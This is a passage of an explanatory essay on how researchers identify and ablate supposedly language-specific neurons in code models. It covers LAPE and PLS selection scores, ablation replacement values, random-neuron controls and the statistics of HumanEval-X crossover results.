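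The evidence for a double dissociation between language and reasoning is fairly good. For language and code, evidence for one of the two dissociations is missing, and evidence for the other depends on one operation.

| | Language | Reasoning | Understanding code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe aphasia | Impaired, in careful tests of a few patients | Spared for list rules, matrix puzzles and arithmetic | No controlled test |
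| Damage or disruption elsewhere | Verbal fluency not predicted by multiple-demand damage in 80 patients; object naming spared in one engineer | Fluid intelligence reduced by multiple-demand damage in 80 patients | Briefly impaired in one engineer |

The reasoning results and the scans of programmers make it plausible that a programmer with severe aphasia could still understand code. Testing this prediction in even one such programmer could provide better evidence than any study so far.

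## Choosing candidate neurons and removing them

Unlike neuropsychologists, who have to wait for a patient with the right injury, researchers with a copy of a code model can create the damage themselves. They first have to decide which neurons to remove and what numbers to put in place of their activations, and both decisions can change the result.

### Choosing neurons by how often they are active

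LAPE, or language activation probability entropy, measures how concentrated a neuron's activity is in a few languages. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) devised it for natural languages in *Language-Specific Neurons*. They ran language models on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages and recorded how often each neuron's gate, Swish(g · x), was above zero.

Let p₁ be the share of tokens in language 1 at which the neuron is active, p₂ the share in language 2, and so on up to pₙ. These shares don't usually add up to 1, so the next step is to divide each of them by their total:

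qₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

The score is the entropy of the results:

LAPE = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + qₙ ln qₙ)

A neuron scores 0 if it is active in only one language and ln n if it is equally active in all n languages. For seven languages, ln n is about 1.95.

Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. A neuron that is active at a single Chinese token and nowhere else would also score 0, so they required a neuron's activation probability in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all the activation probabilities in the model. In the largest model they tested, a neuron had to be active at more than 51.5% of a language's tokens.

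A neuron counts as specific to every language in which it passes the cut-off. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that several languages can therefore share a "language-specific" neuron. About a quarter of the neurons that Tang and colleagues found for Chinese and Japanese were shared by both languages.

### Choosing neurons by their estimated effect

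Yin and colleagues designed the PLS score for code after LAPE gave them inconsistent results. It takes into account how much a neuron affects the model's predictions. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a piece of code, and the gradient at a neuron is the rate at which the loss changes as the neuron's activation changes. A neuron's score for a language is an average over samples of code in that language:

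PLS = average of |activation| × |gradient|

The reason for multiplying the two is that zeroing a neuron changes its activation a by −a. If the loss kept changing at the same rate, the effect would be

change in loss ≈ −a × gradient

For example, if a is 2 and the gradient is −0.03, zeroing the neuron should raise the loss by about 0.06. This gives a quick estimate for every neuron without a separate ablation for each.

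Yin and colleagues then apply three rules. They discard neurons whose score is below a minimum in every language. They require a neuron's highest score to be at least 1.5 times its second highest. Finally, they rank the neurons by their highest score, keep the top 1%, and assign each one to the language where it scored highest.

The estimate can be wrong because the loss rarely keeps changing at the same rate. Li and Janson (2024) object to gradient methods in general for this reason in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Taking absolute values also discards the direction of the effect. If the gradient in the example were +0.03, zeroing the neuron should lower the loss by 0.06, but the PLS score would be the same. A set of "Go neurons" could therefore include some that make the model worse at Go.

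The score also doesn't correct for differences between languages. Yin and colleagues sum the loss over all the tokens in a sample, so a language with longer samples may have larger gradients at every neuron. If Python's gradients were 1.6 times as large as those of the other languages, a neuron that was equally useful in all five would pass the 1.5-to-1 rule for Python. The method found 4,656 Python neurons in Llama-3.1-8B but only 315 Go neurons, an imbalance that Yin and colleagues attribute to Python's stronger activations.

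### A neuron on which the scores disagree

Take the hypothetical neuron that is active when a program has not yet handled a possible failure. Suppose researchers measure it in three languages and get these values:

| | Go | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens at which it is active | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Share after dividing by the total | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| PLS score | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

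The neuron's LAPE score is 1.01, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three languages, so it is very unlikely to be in the lowest 1%. The neuron is also active too rarely to pass the 95th-percentile rule. When Kargaran and colleagues applied that rule to Llama-3.1-8B, the cut-off was 0.554, and this neuron's activation rate never exceeds 0.30.

However, its PLS score for Go is twice its score for Java, so it counts as a Go neuron if it is also in the top 1%, even though it has the same function in all three languages.

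LAPE can also select a neuron that PLS rejects. A neuron that is active on 70% of Go tokens and 1% of Java and Python tokens has a LAPE score of about 0.15. If later layers don't use its output, its gradient is close to zero and its PLS score is too low for selection.

LAPE counts only how often a neuron's gate is above zero, so it can also miss a neuron whose activity clearly differs between languages. If the gate is always near 5 in Go and near 1 in Python, the neuron is active at every token in both, so LAPE treats the two languages alike. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing the whole range of a neuron's gate values across natural languages and selecting neurons whose ranges barely overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, this method found 188 neurons specific to English, and 70% of them had a negative average gate value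 on English text, which makes LAPE badly suited to finding them.

LAPE works only when computed from the gate alone. A neuron's full activation, the gate multiplied by u · x, was positive at about half of the tokens in every language, so counting its positive values would give almost every neuron a score near the maximum.

### Thresholds that decide the answer

A rule that keeps the lowest 1% of scores will always select neurons, even in a model where none are specific to a language. In Llama-3.1-8B, it selects 4,587 neurons. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) tries values from 1% to 5%, and a 5% cutoff would select about 22,900 neurons in the same model.

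Kargaran and colleagues call LAPE "highly dependent" on its thresholds. The standard settings gave them different numbers of neurons for different languages, so they took the same number for each, about 400. This makes the ablations easier to compare, but it assumes that every language has the same number of specific neurons. They then repeated the ablations with other numbers of neurons, and for some languages the apparent specificity depended on how many they removed.

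The choice of languages also affects which neurons look language-specific. A neuron that is active at 60% of tokens in both Go and Rust, and never in other languages, looks exclusive to Go in any experiment that includes Go but leaves out Rust.

Thresholds are still useful if researchers choose them before seeing the ablation results. Trying ten thresholds and reporting the one with the cleanest dissociation is the same mistake as searching thousands of damaged networks for the best pair.

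### Selecting and testing on different data

Neurons, like voxels in a brain scan, can look selective by chance, so researchers need to test them on separate data. Wu and colleagues measured this effect while looking for neurons that respond to particular concepts. In one representative model, the best neurons separated a concept from other material by about six standard deviations in the data used to choose them, but by only about two in new data.

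Tang and colleagues tested their neurons on a separate million tokens per language, all from after September 2022, so that the models had not seen the text in training. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used 500 pairs of sentences to choose units and another 500 to test them.

The test is more demanding when it uses a different kind of text from the one used to select the neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* selected neurons on Wikipedia and tested them on other Wikipedia text and on a separate collection of translated sentences. The effects appeared in both, so the neurons were probably not specific to encyclopedic writing.

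### Shared keywords and other confusions

Many programming languages use the words "if", "for" and "return". Yin and colleagues argue that this overlap makes entropy-based scores misleading, because a neuron that represents loops will be active in every language and so appear not to be specific to any. But if the neuron represents loops in general, the score is correct. It is misleading only if the model relies on the neuron mainly in one language.

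Symbols that are common in one language and rare in others can cause the opposite error. Go programs constantly use ":=" to create variables. Python also has this symbol, but programmers seldom use it. A neuron that responds to ":=" in either language could therefore have a much higher PLS score for Go than for Python. LAPE's frequency cut-off would exclude this neuron because no single keyword or symbol makes up half of a program. For the same reason, it would also exclude neurons that may really be specific to one language, such as a detector for "func".

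A neuron can also seem language-specific because it responds to subject matter. Kargaran and colleagues calculated LAPE from ordinary code files on GitHub. If the Go files there are about network servers more often than files in other languages, a neuron that responds to networking terms will look like a Go neuron. Using programs that solve the same problems in every language would remove this difference, but not the difference in symbols. Researchers could test for the effect of symbols by writing Python programs that use ":=" heavily and checking whether the supposed Go neuron responds.

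### An audit of 17 models

The audit by Wu and colleagues, which looked for a double dissociation between Chinese and English, shows how much the choice of neurons can matter. They used 32 sentences in each language to choose neurons and another 12 to test them. Like Yin and colleagues, they ranked neurons by activation times gradient. They then zeroed the highest-ranked neurons for one language, measured how much the loss rose in both languages, and compared the result with removing the same number of random neurons.

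The selectivity score measures how much more removing a language's neurons harms that language than the other one. For the Chinese neurons, it is the rise in the Chinese loss minus the rise in the English loss. By this measure, the Chinese half of the dissociation held in all 17 models, but the English half held in only five.

The interaction, which is the sum of the two scores, was significantly positive in all 17 models. However, the sum can be positive even when one of the scores is not. In Llama-3.1-8B, the Chinese score was 9.8 and the English score was −0.7, so the interaction was 9.1, entirely because of the Chinese neurons.

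Neither the interaction nor the selectivity scores reveal whether there was a crossover. Suppose an experiment gives these results:

| | Rise in Chinese loss | Rise in English loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese neurons removed | 10 | 0.5 |
| English neurons removed | 3 | 2 |

The English selectivity score is 2 − 3 = −1, so the English half of the dissociation fails by Wu and colleagues' standard. But this is still a crossover, because Chinese is harmed more by removing the Chinese neurons (10 against 3) and English is harmed more by removing the English neurons (2 against 0.5). The English score is negative only because Chinese is easier to disrupt in this example. Some of the 12 models that failed the English test could have had a crossover like this.

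If removing the English neurons raised the English loss by only 0.2, the interaction would still be positive, at 9.5 − 2.8 = 6.7. But there would be no crossover, because removing the Chinese neurons would harm English more than removing the English neurons would.

With only 12 test sentences, a nonsignificant result is also weak evidence that a model has no English-specific neurons. Wu and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test sentences. This shows how much the result depends on those 12 sentences, but not whether they would have chosen different neurons using a different set of 32 sentences.

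In the nine models they retested with neurons ranked by activity, the Chinese score was significant in only seven, the same number as the English score, so the apparent difference between the languages had largely disappeared. The number of neurons removed mattered less, and the Chinese effect was stable whether they removed 0.05% or 1% of neurons.

Wu and colleagues conclude that most models have some language-specific structure, but that the measure of importance affects which language it appears for and how clearly. Similarly, in code models, one method might find clear Go neurons but no clear Java neurons, while another might find the reverse.

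### What to put in place of an activation

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no empty value, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) says there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model. The usual alternatives to zero are the neuron's mean over a set of texts and a "resampled" value, which is the neuron's value on another text chosen at random.

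Suppose a neuron's activation varies between 4 and 6 on Go code, with a mean of 5, and stays near 0 on Python code. While the model works on a Go program, the replacements have these effects:

| Replacement | Value | What the neuron still conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Looks like Python |
| Mean over Go code | 5 | Looks like typical Go, with no detail about this program |
| Mean over Python code | About 0 | Looks like Python |
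| Resampled from other Go code | 4 to 6 | Looks like Go, with details from the wrong program |

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resampled replacements remove information that varies across the texts used to calculate them, but keep whatever is constant. For language-specific neurons, the constant part may be the most important. If a neuron indicates that the program is in Go, replacing its activation with the mean over Go code keeps that information. An experimenter could then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need the neuron.

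Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information that the model needs. Spoofing adds false information, so that the model treats one input as another or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To find out what a neuron contributes, an experimenter needs to measure the effect of deletion with as little spoofing as possible.

Their solution, optimal ablation, searches for the fixed value that does the least damage. No replacement that ignores the input can do better on average. A random replacement is a mixture of fixed values, so its average damage can't be less than that of the best value in the mixture.

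Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated attention heads, which are units of the attention layers, and whole feed-forward blocks. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as replacement with zeros, 33% as much as replacement with means and 18% as much as replacement with resampled values. They attributed the rest to spoofing. These components are much larger than single neurons, so the percentages may not apply to neurons, but the results show that most of the measured damage can come from the replacement values.

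Zeroing neurons can also make them look less important than they are. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification*, zeroing the 188 English neurons raised the English loss by only 0.011, but setting them to their mean over the other six languages raised it by 1.466. These neurons usually have values close to zero on English text, so zeroing them changes little.

This doesn't necessarily mean that 1.466 is the better estimate of what the neurons contribute. Setting them to their values on other languages may have shifted the model's predictions toward another language, which would be spoofing. This suspicion is supported by a further experiment, which tried to switch the model from English to another language by changing both the English neurons and the new language's neurons. The switch worked about 75% of the time when the English neurons had negative averages on English text,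 but only 15% of the time when they had positive averages. The negative group therefore seems to help determine which language the model uses. Forcing such neurons to foreign values shows that they can disrupt English, but not how much worse the model would perform if they simply stopped providing information.

The same caution applies to *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025), which argues that setting a neuron to zero may not really deactivate it. Setting neurons to a low value, such as the 10th percentile of their activations, clearly reduced performance, while setting them to zero did not. The low value may have removed more information than zero did, or it may have been more misleading to the model.

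Replacing activations with zeros sometimes gives similar results to replacing them with their means, but this agreement is reassuring only if the means are well away from zero. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, the damage from the two methods was almost perfectly correlated in five families of models (0.988 to 0.999). The mean activations in those families were almost zero, so both methods inserted nearly the same numbers. In GPT-2, the correlation was only 0.541. Roll and colleagues also got similar results from zeros and overall means when they damaged a model's weights, and again the means were tiny.

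The choice of replacement values matters even more when researchers keep a small set of components and replace everything else, to test whether that set is sufficient for a task. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the kept components preserved 33% of the model's predictions when the rest were set to zero, but only 3% when the rest were given resampled values. Zeroing everything else also removes the components that push the model away from the right answer, which makes the remaining set look more capable than it is.

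Yin and colleagues and Wu and colleagues only set neurons to zero, though Wu and colleagues say that mean ablation would help validate their results. For the 315 Go neurons, a useful check would compare setting them to zero, to their mean over Go code, and to their mean over all five languages. If performance on Go collapsed with zeros but not with the Go mean, the model would need the neurons' average activation on Go code rather than any details they convey about a particular program.

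### Neurons with unusually large activations

Zeroing is especially risky for neurons that are normally very active. A few numbers in a language model's running vector are far larger than the rest and barely change from one text to another. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), setting these numbers to zero made the model's perplexity infinite on all three collections of text tested and reduced its average accuracy on a set of tasks to about 37%. Setting them to their average values instead gave a perplexity of 5.47 on one of the collections and an average accuracy of about 69%.

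The model evidently depends on these numbers being large, but not on their varying with the text. They work more like a fixed setting than a store of information. Someone who only tried setting them to zero could easily have concluded that they held most of the model's knowledge.

The problem applies to neurons because, according to *House of Cards* (2024), these large numbers originate in the hidden units of a feed-forward layer. Zeroing those units could disable the whole model. This may help explain why every score fell to zero when Yin and colleagues removed 12,087 "language-agnostic" neurons, which had high activations in every language. They concluded that the neurons encode universal programming constructs. But a set chosen for high activation is also likely to include the neurons that produce the model's largest activations, and removing those would probably ruin its English as well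 as its code.

The objection is weaker for the Go neurons, since a general breakdown would have ruined Python too. However, a neuron could have unusually large activations only on Go code. Zeroing it would then disturb every later layer on Go and leave Python unaffected, even if the neuron carried no useful information about the program. The neuron would in a sense be selectively necessary for Go, but this would not show that it holds knowledge of Go.

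### Random neurons as a control

Removing any neurons may do some harm, so researchers compare the chosen set with a random one. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, setting the chosen 1% of units to mean values reduced accuracy by 7.88% on average. Doing the same to random units reduced it by 5.82%. Random units had about three-quarters of the effect of the chosen ones, so the whole drop can't be credited to which units were chosen.

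A random set of the same size is often too mild a comparison. Replacing a neuron's activation a with a value r changes the running vector by

(r − a) × o

where o is the neuron's list of output weights. The size of the disturbance depends on how far the activation moves and how large the output weights are. Selection methods often favour strongly active neurons, while most randomly chosen neurons have small activations and hardly change the vector when zeroed. The control neurons should therefore have similar activation sizes, and ideally similar output weights.

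The random control neurons should also come from the same layers as the candidates. Damage to an early layer can affect everything after it, while damage to the last layer affects only the final prediction. Tang and colleagues found that language-specific neurons were concentrated in the lowest and highest layers, whereas neurons drawn at random from the whole model would mostly come from the layers in between.

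*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* includes one of the more careful controls. For each chosen neuron, the experimenters took a random neuron from the same layer and moved it by the same number of standard deviations. The chosen neurons raised the loss in their own language by 1.198 on average, compared with 0.013 for the control neurons. Moving neurons far from their usual values was therefore not enough to cause the damage. The match was imperfect, because one standard deviation can be a much larger change for one neuron than for another.

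A single random set, even a well-matched one, can give a poor idea of what random removal usually does. Yin and colleagues report only one random set for each set of chosen neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 2,290 random neurons lowered the JavaScript score from 40.85% to 25.00%, but removing 4,656 lowered it only to 37.20%. Either a few neurons in the smaller set were especially important or the scores are very noisy.

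With more random sets, researchers can estimate how unusual the chosen set is. If the chosen set were no different from N random sets, the probability that removing it would do the most damage would be 1 / (N + 1). This is 25% with the three random sets in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* and 17% with the five in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026). It takes 19 random sets to lower the probability to 5%.

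This calculation ignores how much more damage removing the chosen set does than removing a random set. The Crawford–Howell test accounts for this, treating the chosen set as the patient and the random sets as the healthy controls. Suppose removing each of ten random sets lowers the Go score by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and removing the chosen set lowers it by 30. Then t = 27 / (2 × √1.1) = 12.9, far larger than we would expect by chance. The test assumes that the effects of random sets roughly follow a bell curve. That may be false if most random sets have little effect but a few include a crucial neuron, so it is still worth testing many random sets.

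To support a claim that a set of neurons is specific to Go, researchers should apply the same test to the difference between the harm to Go and the harm to Python. If removing the set harms performance in both languages more than removing random neurons does, the set is important but not necessarily specific to Go.

Other controls can reveal problems that random sets miss. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) adapted the functional localiser from brain imaging to find units in 16 language and vision-language models that are involved in mathematics or in understanding what other people believe. As controls, they removed 15 random sets of units per model and, separately, the units with the lowest activations. On one mathematics benchmark, removing the lowest-activation units hurt performance significantly more than removing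 the highest-activation units, possibly because the lowest activations were strongly negative, so zeroing them was also a large change.

Jamaa and colleagues then swapped the two sets. Removing the "mathematics" units harmed performance on questions about beliefs more than removing the "belief" units did. Testing each set only on its own task could not have revealed this.

Researchers could also choose control neurons whose removal does as much overall damage as removing the candidates. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) recommends this, along with gradually increasing the number of neurons removed. In a code model, removing the control set might lower the average score over all five languages as much as removing the Go set does. If removing the control set hurt all five languages equally, while removing the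 Go set hurt almost only Go, overall damage could not explain the difference.

### How an ablation differs from a stroke

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, contrast targeted interventions in models with the natural experiments that brain damage provides. An experimenter can undo an ablation, repeat it exactly, or repeat it with slightly less damage, none of which is possible with a stroke. Patients also get tired and improve with practice, which affects their test results. Researchers know how the model performed before the ablation, but they usually have to guess how a patient performed before the stroke.

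However, a thousand experiments on Llama-3.1-8B are still experiments on one individual, and its training may have given it an unusual organisation.

Strokes have an important advantage over ablation as evidence because researchers don't choose the damaged tissue for its expected effect on a test, though they may choose which patients to study. In ablation studies, researchers usually choose neurons for their expected effect. The PLS score estimates how much zeroing a neuron will affect Go and other languages, and the 1.5-to-1 rule keeps neurons with a larger estimated effect on Go. When zeroing them harms Go most, this confirms that the estimates were good, but it is much less surprising than the same pattern would be after a stroke.

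In the hypothetical network with four units, every unit passes a 1.5-to-1 rule for one task, and removing it harms that task more than the other, even though all four units contribute to both tasks.

Using separate data for selection and testing does not solve this problem, because the units would behave the same way on new data. A better test is to predict something that played no part in the selection. For example, if the 315 neurons are dedicated to Go, removing them should also impair the model's ability to find bugs in Go programs, while leaving its ability in Rust and English intact.

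## Reading ablation results across programming languages

The Go result comes from a larger experiment. Yin and colleagues chose sets of neurons for C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript in two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and removed one set at a time. After each removal, they tested the model on the HumanEval-X benchmark, which has the same 164 problems in every language.

The paper gives each loss as a percentage of the intact model's score. Counting the problems solved instead makes it easier to judge which differences are large enough to trust. A score of 34.76%, for example, means 57 of 164 problems solved.

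### Three pairs of languages

In a crossover, the model does worse at each language after losing that language's neurons than after losing the other language's. The table shows how many problems Llama-3.1-8B solved in this test for three language pairs. The neurons were chosen by PLS score, which estimates how much zeroing a neuron changes the model's loss.

| Language tested | Paired with | Intact model | Without its own neurons | Without the other language's neurons |
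|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Python | 57 | 7 | 44 |
| Python | Go | 76 | 13 | 73 |
| C++ | Java | 78 | 11 | 71 |
| Java | C++ | 81 | 45 | 52 |
| Python | JavaScript | 76 | 13 | 82 |
| JavaScript | Python | 67 | 38 | 15 |

Go and Python pass the double dissociation test easily, with gaps of 37 and 60 problems. No single resource that both languages need could produce this pattern. C++ and Java technically pass, but by only 7 problems on Java, where the model solves 45 without its Java neurons and 52 without its C++ neurons.

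Python and JavaScript do not show a double dissociation. Removing the Python neurons harmed performance in both languages more than removing the JavaScript neurons did, as one would expect if both languages used the same resource and the Python set contained more of it.

The results differ for the other model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Without its Python neurons, it solved 72 Python and 159 JavaScript problems. Without its JavaScript neurons, it solved 111 and 131. These scores clearly cross over, and every language scored lowest without its own neurons, so all ten pairs of languages pass the double dissociation test. The narrowest gap is between JavaScript's scores without its own neurons (131) and without the C++ neurons (140).

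LAPE, which selects neurons by how often they are active, does much worse. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the three pairs passes. Removing the JavaScript set raised the JavaScript score from 40.85% to 47.06%, while removing the Python set lowered it to 26.00%. For C++ and Java, both comparisons are the reverse of what a double dissociation requires. Most of the LAPE scores do not equal a whole number of problems out of 164, so Yin and colleagues may have calculated them differently from the PLS scores, perhaps by averaging several runs. Small differences between the two methods therefore mean little, but the large ones clearly favour PLS.

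### How large a gap chance can produce

A model's score depends partly on which problems the benchmark happens to contain and on which three programs the model happens to generate. If the model solves a share p of n problems, the standard error of that share is about

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For Python in the intact Llama model, the standard error is 3.9 percentage points, or 6.4 problems, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 12 or 13 problems in each direction. Yin and colleagues give no error estimates. They used one fixed random seed, so their results are repeatable, but we can't tell how much they would vary with another seed.

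The standard error of a gap between two scores, counted in problems, is

√(n × p₁ × (1 − p₁) + n × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

The standard error of the difference between the two Java scores is √(35.5 + 32.7), or 8.3 problems. The observed gap of seven problems is smaller than that (p = 0.40). The data are compatible with a gap anywhere from 23 problems in the expected direction to nine in the opposite direction, so they do not establish a crossover between C++ and Java.

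This calculation treats the two scores as independent, although they come from the same problems. A paired test could be more sensitive, since it looks only at problems that the model solved after one removal and not the other. But the gap would be significant only if at least 44 of the 45 Java problems solved without the Java neurons were also among the 52 solved without the C++ neurons. That much overlap is unlikely after two such different ablations.

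In one control experiment, Yin and colleagues removed 315 random neurons from Llama-3.1-8B, and the model solved seven more Java problems than before. There is no obvious reason why losing random neurons should help with Java, so the gain is probably noise. It is as large as the gap on which the C++ and Java crossover depends.

The results for the other two pairs are much clearer. The gaps for Go and Python are about six and eight times their standard errors. Python and JavaScript's failure to cross over is also unlikely to be chance, because the gap is 23 problems in the wrong direction, or 3.5 standard errors. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, C++ and Java do cross over reliably. The model solved 66 Java problems without its Java neurons and 96 without its C++ neurons, a gap of 3.4 standard errors.

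Sampling error can also explain some results that seem to need a theoretical explanation. Yin and colleagues note that removing the JavaScript neurons from Llama-3.1-8B improved its Python, and they suggest that the two languages inhibit or compete with each other. But the model solved only six more Python problems, a difference smaller than its standard error of nine.

The same caution applies to their evidence from further training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on Python by updating only the modules that contain its Python neurons, and compared this with LoRA, a common method that trains a small number of added weights. Python scores on another benchmark rose from 36% to 46%, compared with 42% with LoRA. Every score on this benchmark is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 problems per language, so the advantage over LoRA is probably two problems. Their method also did less damage to the other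 languages, with an average loss of 2.6%, compared with 7.0% for LoRA. But it changed fewer weights than LoRA, which alone might explain the smaller loss.

### A preference for one language's syntax

A single quantity that controls how strongly the model prefers one language's syntax to the other's could still explain the crossover between Go and Python. A reversed association would rule this out, but it requires one of the removals to harm both languages reliably. Llama-3.1-8B solved 13 fewer Go problems after its Python neurons were removed, but the standard error is 8.3 (p = 0.12). The corresponding losses in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B are even smaller.

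Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, studied ten code models that tend to write Python when nobody specifies a language. They added up the probabilities of words that begin Rust code, such as "fn", and subtracted the probabilities of words that begin Python code, such as "def". When no language was named, the result favoured Python in 12 of 15 combinations of model and target language, though usually slightly.

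Newer models can also separate the choice of language from the content of a program. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.6-27B programming tasks, then blocked each model's access to the task description so that it had to rely on information it had already stored at later tokens. By adding a pattern to this stored information, they could change either the program's language or its function without changing the other. They could also start with a prompt that specified neither and add both.

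An ablation might therefore disrupt a model's choice of language without removing much of its knowledge of Go. Christensen and colleagues used only four tasks in these experiments, on models they had chosen for storing task information in a convenient place. They also changed patterns across many units, so their results do not show that any particular neuron is necessary for choosing a language.

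The failed programs could help distinguish the explanations. If Llama-3.1-8B began writing Python halfway through its Go programs, the neurons probably help it keep writing Go. If it wrote correct Go syntax but the wrong algorithm, the neurons are doing something else. The programs might also contain small mistakes that stop Go code from compiling but wouldn't stop Python code from running, such as importing a package without using it. If ablation made such mistakes slightly more common, the model could fail nearly every Go problem but few additional Python ones.

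### When random neurons matter more

Yin and colleagues compared each chosen set of neurons with a random set of the same size. The Go results suggest that the damage depended on which neurons were removed, not only on how many. Llama-3.1-8B solved 54 Go problems after 315 random neurons were removed, but seven after the chosen neurons were removed. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the corresponding counts were 95 and seven.

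The Python set in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B is much less convincing:

| Neurons removed | Python | Go | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 126 | 117 | 130 | 161 |
| 9,400 chosen for Python | 72 | 112 | 123 | 159 |
| 9,400 at random | 90 | 85 | 105 | 135 |

Ablating the random neurons had two-thirds as much effect on Python as ablating the chosen neurons. The difference is 18 problems, which is twice its standard error, but it might have been smaller with a different random set.

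Removing random neurons did far more harm to the other languages than removing the Python neurons did. The model solved 32 fewer Go problems after random removal, but only five fewer after the Python neurons were removed. The Python neurons are clearly a more selective set than the random ones, but mainly because removing them harms the other languages less, not because it is especially damaging to Python.

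The selection rule may explain much of this. A random sample of 9,400 neurons probably includes some that the model needs for every language, and the 1.5-to-1 rule excludes most of these. Removing any set that passes the rule should therefore harm other languages less than removing a random set would, even if the neurons contribute little to Python. A better control would use random neurons that also have low scores in Go, C++, Java and JavaScript. If removing those left Python nearly intact, the chosen neurons' effect on Python would be much more informative.

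Random controls also affect claims about related languages. Yin and colleagues argue that the damage spreads between languages with similar syntax, such as C++ and Java. Llama-3.1-8B solved 52 Java problems after its C++ neurons were removed, compared with 69 after random neurons were removed. That supports their argument, though the difference is only about two standard errors. On Go, the model solved 41 problems after the C++ removal and 40 after the random removal, so this comparison provides no evidence about a relationship between Go and C++. The evidence for C++ and Java is stronger in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which solved 96 Java problems after the C++ removal and 125 after the random removal.

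*How Language Models Make Analogies* (2026) uses stricter controls to test whether a model represents an abstract pattern, such as a tipping point, separately from the topic of a text. Silencing the neurons for the pattern removed the pattern but left the model able to name the topic, and silencing the topic's neurons had the reverse effect. The pattern survived when the experimenters silenced random sets with at least as many neurons in every layer, and when they silenced the neurons for a different pattern.

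Even so, this clean double dissociation did not come from dedicated neurons. According to *How Language Models Make Analogies*, most neurons contribute to several patterns or topics, and very few serve only one. Each set contained about 4% of the model's neurons. The result is like the hypothetical four-unit network on a much larger scale.

### Percentages, problems and odds

Removing the JavaScript neurons reduced the number of JavaScript problems solved by 29 in Llama-3.1-8B and by 30 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. As percentages, these drops are 43.3% and 18.6%, which makes the damage look more than twice as severe in Llama. The percentages differ because Llama could solve only 67 problems before the removal, while Qwen could solve 161.

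Comparing odds gives a third answer, that ablation reduced Qwen's performance far more than Llama's. The odds are the number of problems solved divided by the number not solved. They fell from 67/97 to 38/126 in Llama, a factor of 2.3, and from 161/3 to 131/33 in Qwen, a factor of 13.5.

| Measure of the JavaScript loss | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the original score | 43.3% | 18.6% |
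| Problems | 29 | 30 |
| Factor by which the odds fell | 2.3 | 13.5 |

None of these measures is the single correct one, so a claim that an ablation harms one language more than another can depend on the choice of scale, particularly when the intact model is much better at one of the languages. A crossover avoids this problem because it compares two scores in the same language. Solving seven Go problems is worse than solving 44, whether the scores are expressed as counts, percentages or odds.

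Scores near the maximum can also hide damage. Suppose a model has the same chance q of solving each problem in a single attempt. Its chance of solving it at least once in three attempts is

1 − (1 − q)³

If an ablation lowers the per-attempt success rate q from 0.95 to 0.80, the score falls only from 99.99% to 99.2%, or by about one problem in 164. If it lowers q from 0.30 to 0.15, also a loss of 15 points, the score falls from 65.7% to 38.6%. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's JavaScript score is so close to the maximum that several ablations could have harmed the model's JavaScript ability without changing the score.

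The JavaScript score is surprisingly high, since the model solves only 126 of the same problems in Python. The JavaScript tests may accept some incorrect programs. If so, they would also hide damage from ablation, because incorrect programs from the ablated model could still pass.

When ablation reduces every language's score to zero, as it did when Yin and colleagues removed the "language-agnostic" neurons, we cannot tell from the scores which language the ablation affected most.

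### Sets of very different sizes

In Llama-3.1-8B, the Python set has 4,656 neurons, about four times as many as the JavaScript set. This might be why the pair failed the crossover test. Ablating a larger set can reduce performance more in both languages, even if each language also depends on neurons of its own.

The number of neurons removed does not fully explain the damage, since the model still solved 61 JavaScript problems after losing 4,656 random neurons but only 15 after losing the Python set. The size of the Python set could still be why the pair failed, however. If researchers removed only the 1,148 highest-ranked Python neurons, the same number as in the JavaScript set, the model might solve more than the 38 JavaScript problems it solves without the JavaScript neurons. The pair would then pass, provided Python performance still fell enough.

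When the sets are unequal, a pass is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. The argument that a crossover rules out a single resource does not require equally severe ablations, so Go and Python pass even though one set has 315 neurons and the other has 4,656. A failure applies only to the sets researchers removed. Python and JavaScript may share most of their machinery in Llama-3.1-8B, but their failure does not establish this.

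Set sizes are also a poor guide to how much of a model is devoted to a language. Go's set is the smallest of the five in Llama-3.1-8B but the second largest in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where it contains 6,110 neurons, a share of all neurons almost six times as large as in Llama.

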